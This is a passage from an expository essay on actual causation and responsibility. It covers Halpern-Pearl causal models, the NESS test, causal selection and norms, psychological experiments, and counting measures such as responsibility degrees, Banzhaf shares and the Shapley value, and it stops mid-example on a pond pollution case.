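The model represents each event with a variable that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. L stands for a lightning strike, MD for the arsonist dropping the match, and FF for a forest fire. Equations specify how the variables depend on one another. If either the lightning or the match is enough for a fire, the equation is FF = max(L, MD), which makes FF 1 when at least one of the other two is 1. If the wood is so wet that a fire takes both, the equation is FF = min(L, MD).

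Each equation works in one direction, calculating the left side from the right. To find out what would have happened without the match, we intervene on the model by replacing whatever normally determines MD with MD = 0. We then leave the other equations alone and recalculate FF. The lightning still strikes, because it doesn't depend on the match in the model.

Halpern and Pearl say that X = x is an actual cause of an outcome in a given model if it meets three conditions:

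1. X did have the value x, and the outcome did occur.
2. We can divide the variables into a group Z, which contains X and forms the path to the outcome, and a group W, which contains the rest, and choose values for W such that:
   - (a) with W at those values, some change to X would prevent the outcome; and
   - (b) with X at its actual value, the outcome still occurs if we give any of the variables in W their chosen values, even if we also hold any of the variables in Z at their actual values.
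3. X contains nothing superfluous. This matters when X combines several variables, and it stops "dropping a match and sneezing" from being a cause of the fire.

Condition 2(a) applies the but-for test under changed circumstances, and 2(b) limits the changes we may make. The forest fire example shows why we need to change the circumstances.

| What happens | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
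| Lightning and match | Fire | Fire |
| Match only | Fire | No fire |
| Lightning only | Fire | No fire |
| Neither | No fire | No fire |

If the fire needs both the lightning and the match, we can leave the match as it was. There would have been no fire without the lightning, so the lightning passes the ordinary but-for test. If either is enough, the match would have started the fire even without the lightning, but we can put MD in W and set it to 0. Then there is a fire with the lightning and none without it, so the lightning meets conditions 2(a) and 2(b). The lightning is a cause under both equations, and so is the match. The same reasoning applies to the assassins' shots, since Two Assassins matches the first equation and Hardy Victim matches the second.

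### Whose rock hits the bottle

Preemption needs a more detailed model. In the case of Suzy and Billy, where Billy's rock reaches the bottle too late, suppose the only variables are whether Suzy throws (ST), whether Billy throws (BT) and whether the bottle shatters (BS). The bottle shatters if either of them throws, so the equation has the same form as the one for a fire that needs only lightning or a match. Both throws therefore count as causes, which is wrong for Billy's throw.

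No other answer is possible in this model, because the model would be the same if the rocks had hit the bottle together. Halpern therefore adds a variable SH for whether Suzy's rock hits the bottle, and BH for whether Billy's rock hits it while it is still intact. Suzy's rock hits if she throws. Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's does not hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

To test Suzy's throw, we set BT to 0. The bottle then shatters if and only if she throws. With her throw in place, the bottle also shatters under every change to the other variables that condition 2(b) allows, so her throw is a cause.

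To test Billy's throw, we set ST to 0. The bottle again shatters if and only if he throws, so his throw meets condition 2(a). But condition 2(b) requires the bottle to shatter even when we hold BH at its actual value, which is 0 because Billy's rock never hit the intact bottle. With ST and BH both at 0, the bottle stays whole even though Billy throws. His throw therefore fails condition 2(b), and no other division of the variables lets it meet both conditions.

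Halpern considers a quicker solution, giving BS separate values for shattering because of Suzy's rock and shattering because of Billy's. He says this "borders on cheating", since it almost writes the answer into the model. The variables for hitting are better because we can find out which rock hit the bottle without first deciding which one caused it to shatter. Lawyers use the same kind of evidence. To show that A's bullet killed someone and B's did not, they might show that the fatal bullet entered from the left, where A was standing.

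*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern 2015) simplifies the test by letting us freeze variables only at their actual values while we change the suspected cause. We can therefore no longer imagine that Billy did not throw when we test Suzy's throw. If we freeze BH at 0 and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle shatters without it whichever variables we freeze.

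Surprisingly, under this version an overdetermining event is not a cause by itself. If either lightning or a match is enough to start a fire, removing the lightning while the match stays as it was does not prevent the fire. The lightning and the match together are a cause, and each is what Halpern calls "part of a cause". This resembles Mackie's cluster, but this version also handles preemption, which the group test did not. When A's bullet arrives just before B's, we can hold fixed the fact that B's bullet did not reach V while V was alive. A's shot then passes the test by itself, and B's is not even part of a cause.

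### How the two approaches compare

Setting the match to 0 has much the same effect as leaving it out of a sufficient set, and the two approaches usually agree. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) formulated a version of the NESS test in causal models. He gave conditions under which it is equivalent to the Halpern–Pearl definition, and these conditions hold in all the examples he and Pearl had considered.

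Halpern objects that the NESS test, as Wright states it, never defines sufficiency. In one of Wright's examples, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. Wright says that the poison would be a cause only if Pamela had been alive when it took effect. Halpern agrees that this matters, but he does not see how it makes the set containing the poisoning insufficient for her death. Once Pamela has drunk the tea, she will end up dead in any case, because the poison will kill her unless she has already died.

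He also asks where the list of conditions should stop, since some people might be immune to the poison, or someone might have given Pamela an antidote. A causal model resolves this because the modeler states in advance which variables matter and how the outcome depends on them. If the model includes a variable for whether Pamela was alive when the poison took effect, the shot counts as a cause and the poisoning does not, for the same reason that the model distinguishes Suzy from Billy.

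Wright's appeal to complete causal generalizations answers the first complaint in substance, since death by poisoning requires a living victim. But someone still has to write the generalization down, and a structural equation is one way to do that. Models also help control what can go into a set. Fumerton and Kress describe a trick that makes a man's blue shirt a cause of a fire in his basement. If N is everything that was really sufficient for the fire, then the statement "either he is not wearing a blue shirt or N is the case" is true. Together with the fact that he is wearing one, it entails N, and therefore the fire. Neither statement entails the fire alone, so the shirt is a necessary element of a sufficient set. We can block the trick by allowing only simple statements about the value of a variable into the set.

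### Who chooses the variables?

Whether something counts as a cause depends on the model, so two people can use the same definition and disagree about the causes. If a model of a patient's lung cancer has no variable for smoking, smoking cannot be a cause in that model. Halpern regards this as an advantage because it shifts the argument to which model describes the world better.

That is a good answer for Suzy and Billy, because their rocks arrived at different times and a model that cannot represent this leaves out a relevant fact. It is less convincing when two situations have the same equations but seem to differ in what caused the outcome. In an example from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, and a bodyguard, unaware of this, puts in an antidote. The victim survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, just as the forest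 burns if there is lightning or a match. The definition therefore counts the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival, although there was no poison to neutralize.

To solve this, Halpern ranks possible situations by how normal they are and ignores changes that lead to situations not normal enough compared with what happened. He admits that this gives the modeller even more freedom, because a suitable ranking can remove almost any cause. Wright's test seems to handle this case more easily, since an antidote can save someone from poison only if there is poison.

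Unequal contributions are harder for both approaches. In another of Wright's examples, one defendant discharges 15 units of effluent and another discharges 13, and it takes 14 to cause the injury. The larger discharge is clearly a cause. Under the earlier Halpern–Pearl definition, whether the smaller one is also a cause depends on what amounts the first defendant could have released. If he could only have released all 15 units or none, the second discharge makes no difference in either case and is not a cause. If he could have released any whole number of units, the second discharge is a cause, because it would have made the difference if he had released 4.

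In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) objects to this kind of dependence. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, and Julie gives him a full one. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, Jane is not a cause of Bob's death if Julie could have given him nothing, but she is part of a cause if Julie's only alternative was to give him half a dose. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why what Jane did to Bob should depend on an option that Julie did not take. The objection has force, because no further fact about the poison in Bob's body would settle whether Jane is part of a cause.

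Wright avoids the problem by describing the larger contribution less precisely. If Julie gave a full dose, she also gave at least half a dose. A set containing "Julie gave at least half a dose" and Jane's half dose is sufficient for Bob's death, but would not be without Jane's contribution. So Jane is a cause, whatever Julie's options were. Puppe rejects this use of "at least". She thinks that when one contribution was enough by itself, a smaller one that was not enough by itself is not a cause.

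Another of Wright's examples supports his side. A chain can hold 200 pounds, but Bob lets a link rust until it can hold only 150. Carol then loads the chain with 220 pounds, and it breaks at the rusty link. That load would have broken even a sound chain, so a set that includes the full 220 pounds is sufficient without the rust. The rust is necessary only if we describe the load as, say, at least 200 pounds. Since the chain broke at the rusty link, it would be odd to deny that the rust contributed.

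These disputes do not affect the simpler cases. When several acts take effect together and each is enough for the harm, or any two out of three are enough, each act is a cause or at least part of one. Courts that hold both culpable parties liable in such cases therefore do not have to impose liability without causation, contrary to what Edelman supposes. A backup that never took effect is not a cause, as long as the generalization or the model includes the step it failed to complete.

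The tests still count a great many things as causes. Fumerton and Kress imagine a switchman who fails to prevent a train collision. Any set that was truly sufficient for the collision must include the fact that Bill Gates was not supervising him, so that fact passes the NESS test too. The tests also don't measure how much each cause contributed. They count A's shot as a cause in both Two Assassins and Hardy Victim, and they count one of the twenty-six mill owners' discharges as no less a cause than the only bullet in One Assassin.

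## How one cause is picked out as the relevant one

We usually name one or two causes of a harm and leave out the rest. An investigator of a train collision, for example, would not report Bill Gates's failure to supervise the switchman. Philosophers disagree about whether this selection reflects something about causation or only something about the people selecting.

A road accident shows where they differ. A driver is doing 45 miles per hour on a wet street with a limit of 30. A pedestrian looking at her phone steps off the kerb. The driver brakes, but the car slides into her and breaks her leg. Suppose she would have been unhurt if he had kept to the limit, if she had looked up, or if the road had been dry. His speed, her inattention and the wet road then all pass the but-for test, as does the invention of the car.

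### Four accounts of the selection

Neither Mill nor Lewis treated picking out one cause as part of causation, and Lewis attributed it to "principles of invidious discrimination". On their view, the speed, the phone and the wet road are causes in the same sense. The driver's insurer will cite the phone, and a highway engineer will cite the road surface. Both are right as long as neither denies that the other factors were also causes.

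This view keeps our interests out of causation, but it doesn't explain why people agree as much as they do about which cause to pick out. Hardly anyone would mention the invention of the car, whatever their interest in the accident.

Mackie argued that we make causal claims against a background, which he called the causal field. We hold the facts in this field fixed, and relative to it they are background conditions rather than causes. Halpern similarly takes the oxygen and the dryness of the wood as given in his model of the forest fire.

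In the road accident, a police officer may hold fixed the weather and the usual behaviour of pedestrians, which leaves the speed as the cause. Someone studying the dangers of phones may hold fixed the weather and the usual behaviour of drivers, which leaves the phone. They don't contradict each other, because they use different fields. Mackie wrote that when we want to know who is responsible, our choice of field depends on "our moral expectations, our views about what is normal and proper". Roads are often wet in November, and we expect drivers to allow for it. So we put the wet road in the background, but not the speeding or the inattention.

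Hart and Honoré tried to say more precisely what stands out. Honoré wrote in an earlier entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that we explain an outcome most persuasively by citing either a condition that is abnormal in the context or a deliberate act meant to produce the outcome. Nobody in the road accident meant to hurt anyone, so only the first criterion applies. It picks out the speeding rather than the wet road, and probably the pedestrian's inattention too. If so, the accident has two causes, and a court can reduce her compensation because her negligence was one of them. If she had thrown herself in front of the car to get injured, her deliberate act would be the natural explanation, even if the car had moved in the same way.

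The criterion does not specify whether "abnormal" means unusual or improper. If most drivers on this street do 45, the speeding is improper but not unusual, so it is unclear whether it counts as abnormal.

Schaffer has argued that causal claims are contrastive. In full, they say that one thing rather than another caused one outcome rather than another. The driver's doing 45 rather than 30 caused the car to hit the pedestrian rather than stop short of her. His doing 45 rather than 60 did not, because the car would also have hit her at 60. Changing the outcome we ask about can also change the answer:

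| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why did the car hit her rather than stop in time, as a car doing 30 would have? | The speed |
| Why did it hit her rather than the man beside her, who looked up and waited? | The phone |
| Why did it hit her tonight rather than last night, when both of them behaved in the same way on a dry road? | The wet road |

These questions have factual answers, so the contrastive account explains how people can select different causes without disagreeing about what happened. But it does not determine which question a court should ask. The law often settles this by describing the defendant's act in terms of a rule. Honoré points out that it may be relevant that a motorist drove at sixty in a built-up area, but not that he drove a Mercedes. The natural contrast is then with driving lawfully. Norms therefore play much the same role as in Mackie's account, except that they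 determine the contrast instead of the background.

### When someone else intervenes

Selection is especially difficult when the harm comes about through a later event that the first wrongdoer did not plan. Kaiserman compares three cases:

- Bomb: A plants a bomb outside V's house and lights the fuse. The fuse burns down, and the bomb kills V.
- Intervening Agent: The fuse goes out. B, another enemy of V, happens to walk past and relights it. The bomb kills V.
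- Lightning: The fuse goes out, and a lightning strike relights it. The bomb kills V.

V would have survived in all three cases if A had not planted the bomb. Yet A seems much less responsible for the death in Intervening Agent than in Bomb. Kaiserman rejects the explanation that B has taken over some of A's responsibility, because A also seems less responsible in Lightning, and lightning can't take over anyone's responsibility.

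The philosopher Michael Zimmerman tentatively suggested that later agents matter because their acts are hard to foresee and control. But A could foresee V's death equally well in all three cases. A could not foresee how it would come about, though Kaiserman doubts that this matters. If I shoot someone without knowing that my gun fires its bullets electrically, my ignorance does not make me less responsible.

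Kaiserman's own explanation is causal. In Bomb, A's act was sufficient for V's death in the circumstances, which include the state of the fuse and V's location. In the other two cases it was not sufficient, because the fuse went out. Something had to relight it, and neither a murderous passer-by nor a lightning strike is normal enough to count as background. So A's act only contributed to causing the death, whether B or the lightning relit the fuse. This is why Kaiserman thinks both cases reduce A's responsibility in the same way.

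The law has separate rules for the two cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry on causation in the law, a later human act breaks the causal chain in Anglo-American law only if it meets several conditions. The person must be a responsible agent, which excludes very young children, and must act voluntarily, without coercion, and for reasons the defendant did not supply. They must also be seriously at fault, which usually means they intended the harm. B meets these conditions, so A would not be liable for V's death, though he could still be guilty of attempted murder.

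A freakishly large natural event breaks the causal chain, and so does an extraordinary coincidence that the defendant did not exploit. Lightning striking an extinguished fuse looks like such a coincidence, in which case A would escape liability for the death here too. However, another legal maxim, that no harm is too remote if the defendant intended it, supports holding A liable. If the chain breaks, A is not legally liable for the death at all, whereas Kaiserman holds that A is still responsible to a lesser degree.

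The two approaches also differ if B is merely careless. Suppose B drops a cigarette and it happens to land on the fuse. A's act was still insufficient without B's, so Kaiserman's reasoning reduces A's responsibility, as long as we don't treat B's carelessness as normal. But under the legal rule for human acts, negligence is not enough to break the causal chain.

Courts have not always followed that rule. *Causal superseding* (Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues, 2015) discusses Carter v Towne, an 1870 case in which the defendant had sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt hid it where they knew the child could get at it, and the child was later injured. The court held that the defendant had not caused the injury, because the mother and aunt had been negligent.

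The rules on intervention apply only to later events. If the pedestrian in the road accident had unusually brittle bones, the driver would be liable for the whole injury, because the law requires defendants to take their victims as they find them. Abnormality alone can't explain this difference, since a rare bone disease may be as abnormal as a rare coincidence. Honoré's explanation is that an intervention changes the course of events, while the victim's condition is part of the situation in which the defendant acts.

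Honoré also gave a moral reason for limiting responsibility in this way. If we attributed outcomes to everyone whose acts were necessary for them, a student's success in an exam would belong equally to her parents, her teacher and her doctor. She would lose the sense that it was her own achievement.

Critics reply that the criteria are too vague for difficult cases. If a hospital wrongly treats a pedestrian whom a careless motorist has injured, the critics would ask whether the hospital alone should bear the risk of its mistakes, rather than whether the treatment was abnormal enough to break the causal chain. They also doubt that criteria for explaining events should decide who is responsible for them. The second objection seems stronger. An unusual event may be the most informative thing to mention because the listener already knows about everything else, and that has little to do with fault.

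German civil law long relied on probability. Under the theory Johannes von Kries proposed in 1886, an act causes a harm only if it significantly raises the objective probability of that harm. Suppose someone wrongly blocks a path, and a walker forced onto a dangerous route beside a canal falls in. Blocking the path is a cause of the harm. But wrongly delaying a passenger, who then takes a later plane that crashes, is not a cause, because the delay did not significantly raise the probability of being in a crash. The theory has difficulty when a stranger deliberately throws the walker into the canal. We would attribute the injury to the stranger, even though blocking the path made an injury there more likely. So a test based on probability still seems to need a rule about intervening acts.

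### Experiments on norms and causes

Hart and Honoré thought they were describing common sense, and psychologists have since tested how ordinary people select causes. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes the best known experiment, by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser. In the scenario, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are not, but both usually do. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to take an important message and has no pens left. Participants were much more willing to agree that the professor caused the problem than that the assistant did.

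In a later version, both groups were allowed to take pens, and participants were less inclined to call the professor a cause. In another version, the assistants were allowed to take pens but never did, while the professors always took them despite being forbidden to. Participants still tended to select the professor. So when one act is unusual and the other is improper, people seem to give more weight to impropriety.

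Kominsky and colleagues asked whether one person's wrongdoing also makes someone else seem less of a cause. In their first experiment, with 60 participants, Sue buys the left-hand bookend of a pair and Bill either buys or steals the right-hand one. In the second, with 120 participants, Suzy and Billy use a central computer at the same time, and this unexpectedly deletes some emails. Billy either has permission to use the computer at that time or does not.

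The third experiment, with 240 recruits, varied whether both acts were necessary. Suzy and Billy arrive at an office and set off a motion detector, which takes two people to trigger in one version and only one in the other. The fourth, with 120 recruits, varied how likely an event was instead of whether an act was wrong. Alex wins a game that requires both flipping heads and rolling a high enough total with two dice, or, in another version, just one of these. The total has to be above 2, which is very likely, or above 11, which is very unlikely.

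Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Sue, Suzy or the coin flip was the cause. Sue's and Suzy's actions and the odds on the coin never changed.

| Case | Rating when the other factor was normal | Rating when it was abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Bookends, both needed | 4.40 | 3.37 |
| Computer, both needed | 4.12 | 2.13 |
| Motion detector, both needed | 4.11 | 2.46 |
| Motion detector, either enough | 4.62 | 4.53 |
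| Coin and dice, both needed | 5.19 | 2.88 |
| Coin and dice, either enough | 4.27 | 4.46 |

An abnormal factor made the other factor seem less of a cause when both were needed, but made no significant difference when either was enough. The researchers suggest that Billy's breaking a rule makes people imagine him obeying it. If the detector needs two people, Suzy would not have set it off then, so her arrival seems less sufficient. If it needs only one, she would have set it off anyway. Kaiserman's account of the bomb cases relies on a similar idea, since A's act would not have been sufficient without the abnormal event.

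The effect also appeared when the deleted emails contained viruses and the result was welcome. Suzy's rating fell from 4.27 to 2.90 even though there was nothing to excuse her for, which suggests that participants weren't simply excusing her once they had someone else to blame.

Icard and colleagues turned this idea into a formula. Suppose that factors C and A both occur, and let P(C) and P(A) stand for how normal each one is, from 0 to 1. They propose that people judge C's strength as a cause by combining its necessity and its sufficiency:

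strength of C = (1 − P(C)) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency

The more normal C is, the more weight its sufficiency receives. If C and A are both needed, the necessity of C is 1 and its sufficiency is P(A), because C is enough only when A also occurs. If either is enough, the necessity of C is 0 and its sufficiency is 1, so its strength is P(C).

Suppose P(A) is 0.5 and P(C) falls from 0.9 to 0.1. If both factors are needed, C's strength rises from 0.55 to 0.95, as in the pen case. If either is enough, C's strength falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The formula therefore predicts that a wrongdoer will sometimes seem less of a cause because he did wrong.

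Two experiments, each with 480 recruits, confirmed this. When both acts were needed for the outcome, agreement that Billy caused it rose from 3.37 to 5.61 if he broke a rule. When either act was enough, breaking a rule lowered it from 4.18 to 3.25. Improbable events showed the same pattern, with agreement rising from 4.58 to 5.58 when both events were needed and falling from 4.67 to 3.89 when either was enough.

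Picking out one cause may be useful. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) considers a speaker who wants to help someone control whether a house catches fire. If a fire needs both a common factor and a rare one, the speaker should mention the rare one, because the common one is usually present and the rare one usually decides whether there is a fire. If either factor is enough to cause a fire, the speaker should mention the common one, because the rare one is usually absent and the outcome usually depends on the common one.

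Other psychologists think that blame distorts these judgements. In a 1992 study by Mark Alicke, participants considered a driver who was speeding home more of a cause of a collision if he wanted to hide cocaine than if he wanted to hide an anniversary present for his parents. The philosopher Justin Sytsma replied that people also assume the driver with the cocaine is a worse driver, which would be relevant to the collision.

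Güver and Kneer (2025), in *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias*, tried to avoid this problem by using rules that had nothing to do with the harm. Their five experiments had 2,688 participants in total. In one scenario, Lauren launches coloured powder over the crowd at a music festival, not knowing that it can burn. Mark's cigarette ignites it, and several people are injured. One version mentions no rule about smoking, and another says smoking is forbidden. In a third, the festival bans going topless and Mark attends in his underwear. In the last, the organisers ask everyone to wear a green cap to help break a world record, and Mark decides not to.

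The first experiment had 195 participants after exclusions, and each read one version. Compared with the version without a rule, participants rated Mark as more of a cause by 1.01 standard deviations when he broke the smoking ban, by 0.63 when he broke the dress code and by 0.45 when he refused the cap. A counterfactual explanation does not easily account for the last two results, because the powder would still have caught fire if Mark had been fully dressed or had worn the cap.

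A second experiment showed 287 participants the version without a rule side by side with one of the others. The smoking ban still made a difference of 0.70 standard deviations, but the differences for the dress code and the cap fell to 0.09 and 0.04 and were no longer significant. Güver and Kneer conclude that people first want to blame Mark and then exaggerate his causal role to justify blaming him, but correct themselves when they see that the rule is irrelevant.

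That seems right about the cap, but bias does not easily explain why wrongdoers seem less of a cause when either act alone is enough to produce the harm. The two sets of results are compatible if norms affect causal judgements in more than one way, a possibility Icard and colleagues accept. Some of the influence comes from thinking about relevant alternatives, and some from disapproval that has nothing to do with the harm.

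### Can causation still justify blame?

If what counts as the cause of a harm depends partly on norms, it is unclear how causation can give us an independent reason to blame anyone. Suppose we call the driver's speeding the cause of the pedestrian's injury because he should not have been speeding. If we then blame him because he caused the injury, we seem to be using the same judgement twice. The legal philosopher Desmond Clarke, whom Simester (2017) quotes in *Causation in (Criminal) Law*, worried that it would then be "a mere tautology" to hold people liable for injuries because they caused them.

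The English case R v Hughes (2013) shows how a court can pick out one cause as the relevant one. Hughes was uninsured but driving safely when a car on the wrong side of the road hit his. The other driver died, and prosecutors charged Hughes with causing death by driving while uninsured. His driving made a difference compared with staying at home, but not compared with driving the same way with insurance. The Supreme Court held that causing the death required some fault in how he controlled the car. This spared Hughes a harsh conviction but made fault part of causation.

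Simester argues that the court was wrong about causation, because some causal findings don't depend on norms. He compares two stabbing cases. In Smith, people carrying the victim to a medical station dropped him twice, and the medical officer there gave him the wrong treatment, but he was still bleeding from the stab wound when he died. In Jordan, the wound had largely healed when doctors gave the victim a drug he was known not to tolerate, along with too much fluid, and this killed him. A forensic scientist could discover that the wound contributed to the death in Smith and not in Jordan without knowing whether anyone had acted wrongly.

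This shows that norms don't decide everything, but it doesn't settle which cause to select, because the pedestrian's step into the road was as much a part of the physical process as the speeding. Simester also accepts that courts need normative arguments when a later act intervenes, and that criminal law and the law of civil wrongs may reasonably treat such acts differently.

Kaiserman replies that norms affect what a causal claim means, but not whether the claim is true once its meaning is settled. He compares causal claims to "It's raining here". The context determines which place "here" refers to, and the weather determines whether it is raining there. Similarly, our views about what is normal determine which facts we hold fixed when we ask what caused the pedestrian's injury. Once we have fixed them, the answer depends on what happened. Two people who agree about all the physical facts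 may therefore disagree about whether the speeding or the inattention caused the injury, because they hold different facts fixed.

In *What Explains Causal Selection*, Woodward (2026) similarly argues that selecting a cause is only one kind of causal judgement, and that it is a mistake to look for a single concept of cause behind all of them. If so, norms can affect which cause we select without affecting our judgement of whether a factor contributed.

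Kaiserman's reply does show that norms can't turn just anything into a cause. If the driver had been speeding but the car would have hit the pedestrian in the same way at 30, no view about proper driving would make his extra speed a cause of her broken leg. Causation therefore still helps to justify blame.

The reply works less well when we ask whether someone caused a harm or only contributed to it. In Intervening Agent, A's act was insufficient for V's death only because we did not count B's murderous intentions as part of the background. If we hold those intentions fixed, A's act is sufficient. Kaiserman thinks the difference between causing and contributing affects how responsible A is, so on this view norms affect A's responsibility through the choice of background.

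Using norms to pick out a cause need not be circular, because we can usually decide what is normal before deciding how much to blame someone. We don't need an opinion about A to know that people should not relight bomb fuses. The reasoning would be circular if a juror called Mark the cause of the festival injuries because the juror already disapproved of him for refusing to wear a green cap.

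## Measuring shares by counting

The NESS and Halpern–Pearl tests have only two results, cause or not a cause, but both involve something we can count. Under the NESS test, an act may be necessary to one sufficient set or to many. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, we may have to change one other thing or several before the outcome depends on the act. Economists developed another method to divide the costs or profits of joint projects. All these methods give exact numbers, but the numbers often differ, sometimes even in which of two people they show contributing more.

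### Counting changes

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* compares two elections, each with eleven voters. Mr B beats Mr G 11–0 in one and 6–5 in the other. Under the earlier Halpern–Pearl definition of causation, everyone who voted for Mr B is a cause of his victory in both elections. But Chockler and Halpern think each of these voters is less responsible when the vote is 11–0 than when it is 6–5.

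They define the degree of responsibility of an act for an outcome as

1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of changes we must make to what happened before the outcome depends on the act. An act that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

In the 6–5 vote, any one of Mr B's supporters could have reversed the result by switching sides. We don't have to change anything else, so N is 0 and each of the six has a degree of 1. Mr G's five voters have a degree of 0. In the 11–0 vote, we have to move five voters to Mr G before any of Mr B's remaining supporters becomes decisive, so N is 5 and each of the eleven voters has a degree of 1/6. If the vote had been 1,001 to none, each voter's degree would have been 1/501.

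These degrees measure something closer to redundancy than to shares. Shares would add up to 1, but the degrees add up to 6 in the close election and 11/6 in the unanimous one, and several people can each have a degree of 1 for the same outcome. Chockler and Halpern point out that engineers could use the degrees to check how well a system tolerates faults. If each of three components has a degree of 1/3 for keeping a system running, the system can lose any two of them and still work. Whether redundancy among people makes each of them less responsible is a separate and disputed question.

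The degree also depends on the causal model. Suppose Suzy's rock breaks the bottle just before Billy's arrives. In a model that includes only who threw, each has a degree of 1/2, because we have to remove the other's throw before theirs makes a difference. In a model that also includes whose rock hit, Billy's degree is 0 and Suzy's is 1. Suzy's throw makes a difference if we hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit, and this does not count as a change because it actually happened.

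But to test Suzy's throw in this way, we have to imagine that she doesn't throw and that Billy's perfectly accurate rock misses anyway. Chockler and Halpern allow a modeler to exclude such unreasonable situations. If the modeler does so, we have to remove Billy's throw too, and Suzy's degree falls back to 1/2. This is a large difference for a modelling decision to make, since only her rock touched the bottle.

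### From responsibility to blame

We calculate the degree of responsibility assuming the facts are known. Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which depends on what the agent believed before acting. It is the average degree of responsibility the act would have across the situations the agent thought possible, weighted by how probable the agent thought each situation was.

In their example, ten excellent marksmen fire at a prisoner, who dies. One rifle has a live round and the other nine have blanks, but the marksmen don't know which is which. The marksman with the live round has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each man thinks there is a one in ten chance that the live round is his, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

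The average can also combine intermediate degrees. Suppose Suzy thinks four situations are equally likely when she throws her rock:

- Billy has already broken the bottle, which would give her throw a degree of 0.
- Their rocks will hit together, which would give it 1/2.
- Her rock will hit first, which would give it 1.
- Billy will not throw, which would also give it 1.

Her degree of blame is the average, 5/8.

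A marksman who is certain that his rifle holds a blank has a degree of blame of 0, even if he fires the live round. Using only an agent's actual beliefs would excuse people whose ignorance is their own fault, so Chockler and Halpern also let us use the beliefs the agent should have had. In their example, a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 given what he believed, but high if he should have known about the danger and checked the patient's blood pressure.

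Chockler and Halpern use "blame" in a narrow sense that deliberately leaves out the agent's intentions and the alternatives that were available, and they accept that a moral judgement needs both. Someone who knowingly diverts a trolley from a hundred people towards one would have a degree of blame of 1 for that person's death, although she may deserve praise.

Beckers uses probability differently in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*. On this account, if an agent is responsible for an outcome, his degree of responsibility increases with how much he believed his act would raise the outcome's probability, compared with the alternative that would have made it least likely. Beckers adds a further amount for raising the probability that the agent himself causes the outcome, but leaves its weight open.

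In Beckers's version of Two Assassins, one assassin always shoots when hired, and the other hardly ever does. The reliable assassin expects the victim to live if he doesn't shoot, whereas the unreliable one expects the victim to die anyway. Beckers's measure therefore assigns more responsibility to the reliable assassin. The degree of blame gives the same ranking, with a value close to 1 for the reliable assassin and close to 1/2 for the other.

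### Counting sufficient sets

The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees wanted a measure of causal contribution whose values add up to one. They start from the NESS test and accept that, within a single sufficient set, each element is either necessary or not, with no degrees in between. Suppose the five members of a committee have 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. The first two members vote for it and the others vote against. Neither of the first two could have passed the proposal without the other, so they contributed equally, even though the first has more votes.

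On this view, one act contributes more than another only if it is necessary to more of the sufficient sets. Braham and van Hees use another committee, which has to choose between x and y, to test two ways of counting. The committee chooses x if voter 1 votes for x, or if at least three of voters 2, 3, 4 and 5 do. All five vote for x.

We could count only the minimal sets, in which every vote is necessary, as the strong NESS test requires. Voter 1 is a minimal set by himself. The other minimal sets are the four groups of three from voters 2 to 5, and each of these voters belongs to three of them. Voter 1 therefore has a count of 1 and each of the others has a count of 3. The counts add up to 13, so voter 1 gets 1/13 and each of the others gets 3/13.

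This result is strange because voter 1 gets a third of what each of the others gets, even though only he could have secured x alone. Braham and van Hees therefore prefer to count every set to which a vote is critical, meaning that the set is sufficient with that vote and insufficient without it. The other votes in the set need not be necessary, so this count follows the weak NESS test.

Voter 1 is critical as long as no more than two others are in the set with him:

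| Sets to which voter 1 is critical | Number |
|---|---|
| Voter 1 alone | 1 |
| Voter 1 and one other | 4 |
| Voter 1 and two others | 6 |
| Total | 11 |

If three of the others are in the set, they are enough without voter 1. Voter 2 is critical only if voter 1 is absent and exactly two of voters 3, 4 and 5 are present, which gives three sets. Voters 3, 4 and 5 are likewise critical in three sets each. The total is 11 + (4 × 3) = 23, so voter 1 gets 11/23 and each of the others gets 3/23.

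Political scientists already used both formulas to measure power in voting bodies. The count of minimal sets matches an index proposed by Manfred Holler, and the count of critical sets matches the normalized Penrose–Banzhaf index. In *How to make a difference*, Beisbart and Bovens (2009) explain the Banzhaf measure as the probability that a vote is critical if every combination of votes is equally likely. The other four committee members can vote in 16 ways, and voter 1 is critical in 11 of them, so his power is 11/16, while each of the others has a power of 3/16. Dividing each voter's power by the sum of all five gives 11/23 for voter 1 and 3/23 for each of the others.

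An index of power covers every way people might vote, while Braham and van Hees consider only what people did. In the elections between Mr B and Mr G, all eleven voters have the same power. But if Mr B wins 6–5, the count of critical sets gives 1/6 to each of his six voters and nothing to the other five. If he wins 11–0, it gives 1/11 to everyone. A voter's share therefore falls as the majority grows, as it does under Chockler and Halpern's measure, but here it falls because more people share a fixed total.

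### Averaging over orders of arrival

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing what a group produces among its members. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, apply this rule to overdetermined harms and present their work as a more practical version of Braham and van Hees's approach.

An act's Shapley value is the average harm it adds when we add the acts one at a time, across every possible order. These orders are imaginary, so the method works the same way if all the acts happened at once.

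In one of Ferey and Dehez's examples, three firms pour a chemical into a pond where someone raises salmon. More than 75 units will kill the fish. Firm 1 pours in 50 units, and firms 2 and 3 pour in 30 each. Firm 1's discharge is necessary for the deaths but not sufficient. Neither of the other discharges is necessary or sufficient.

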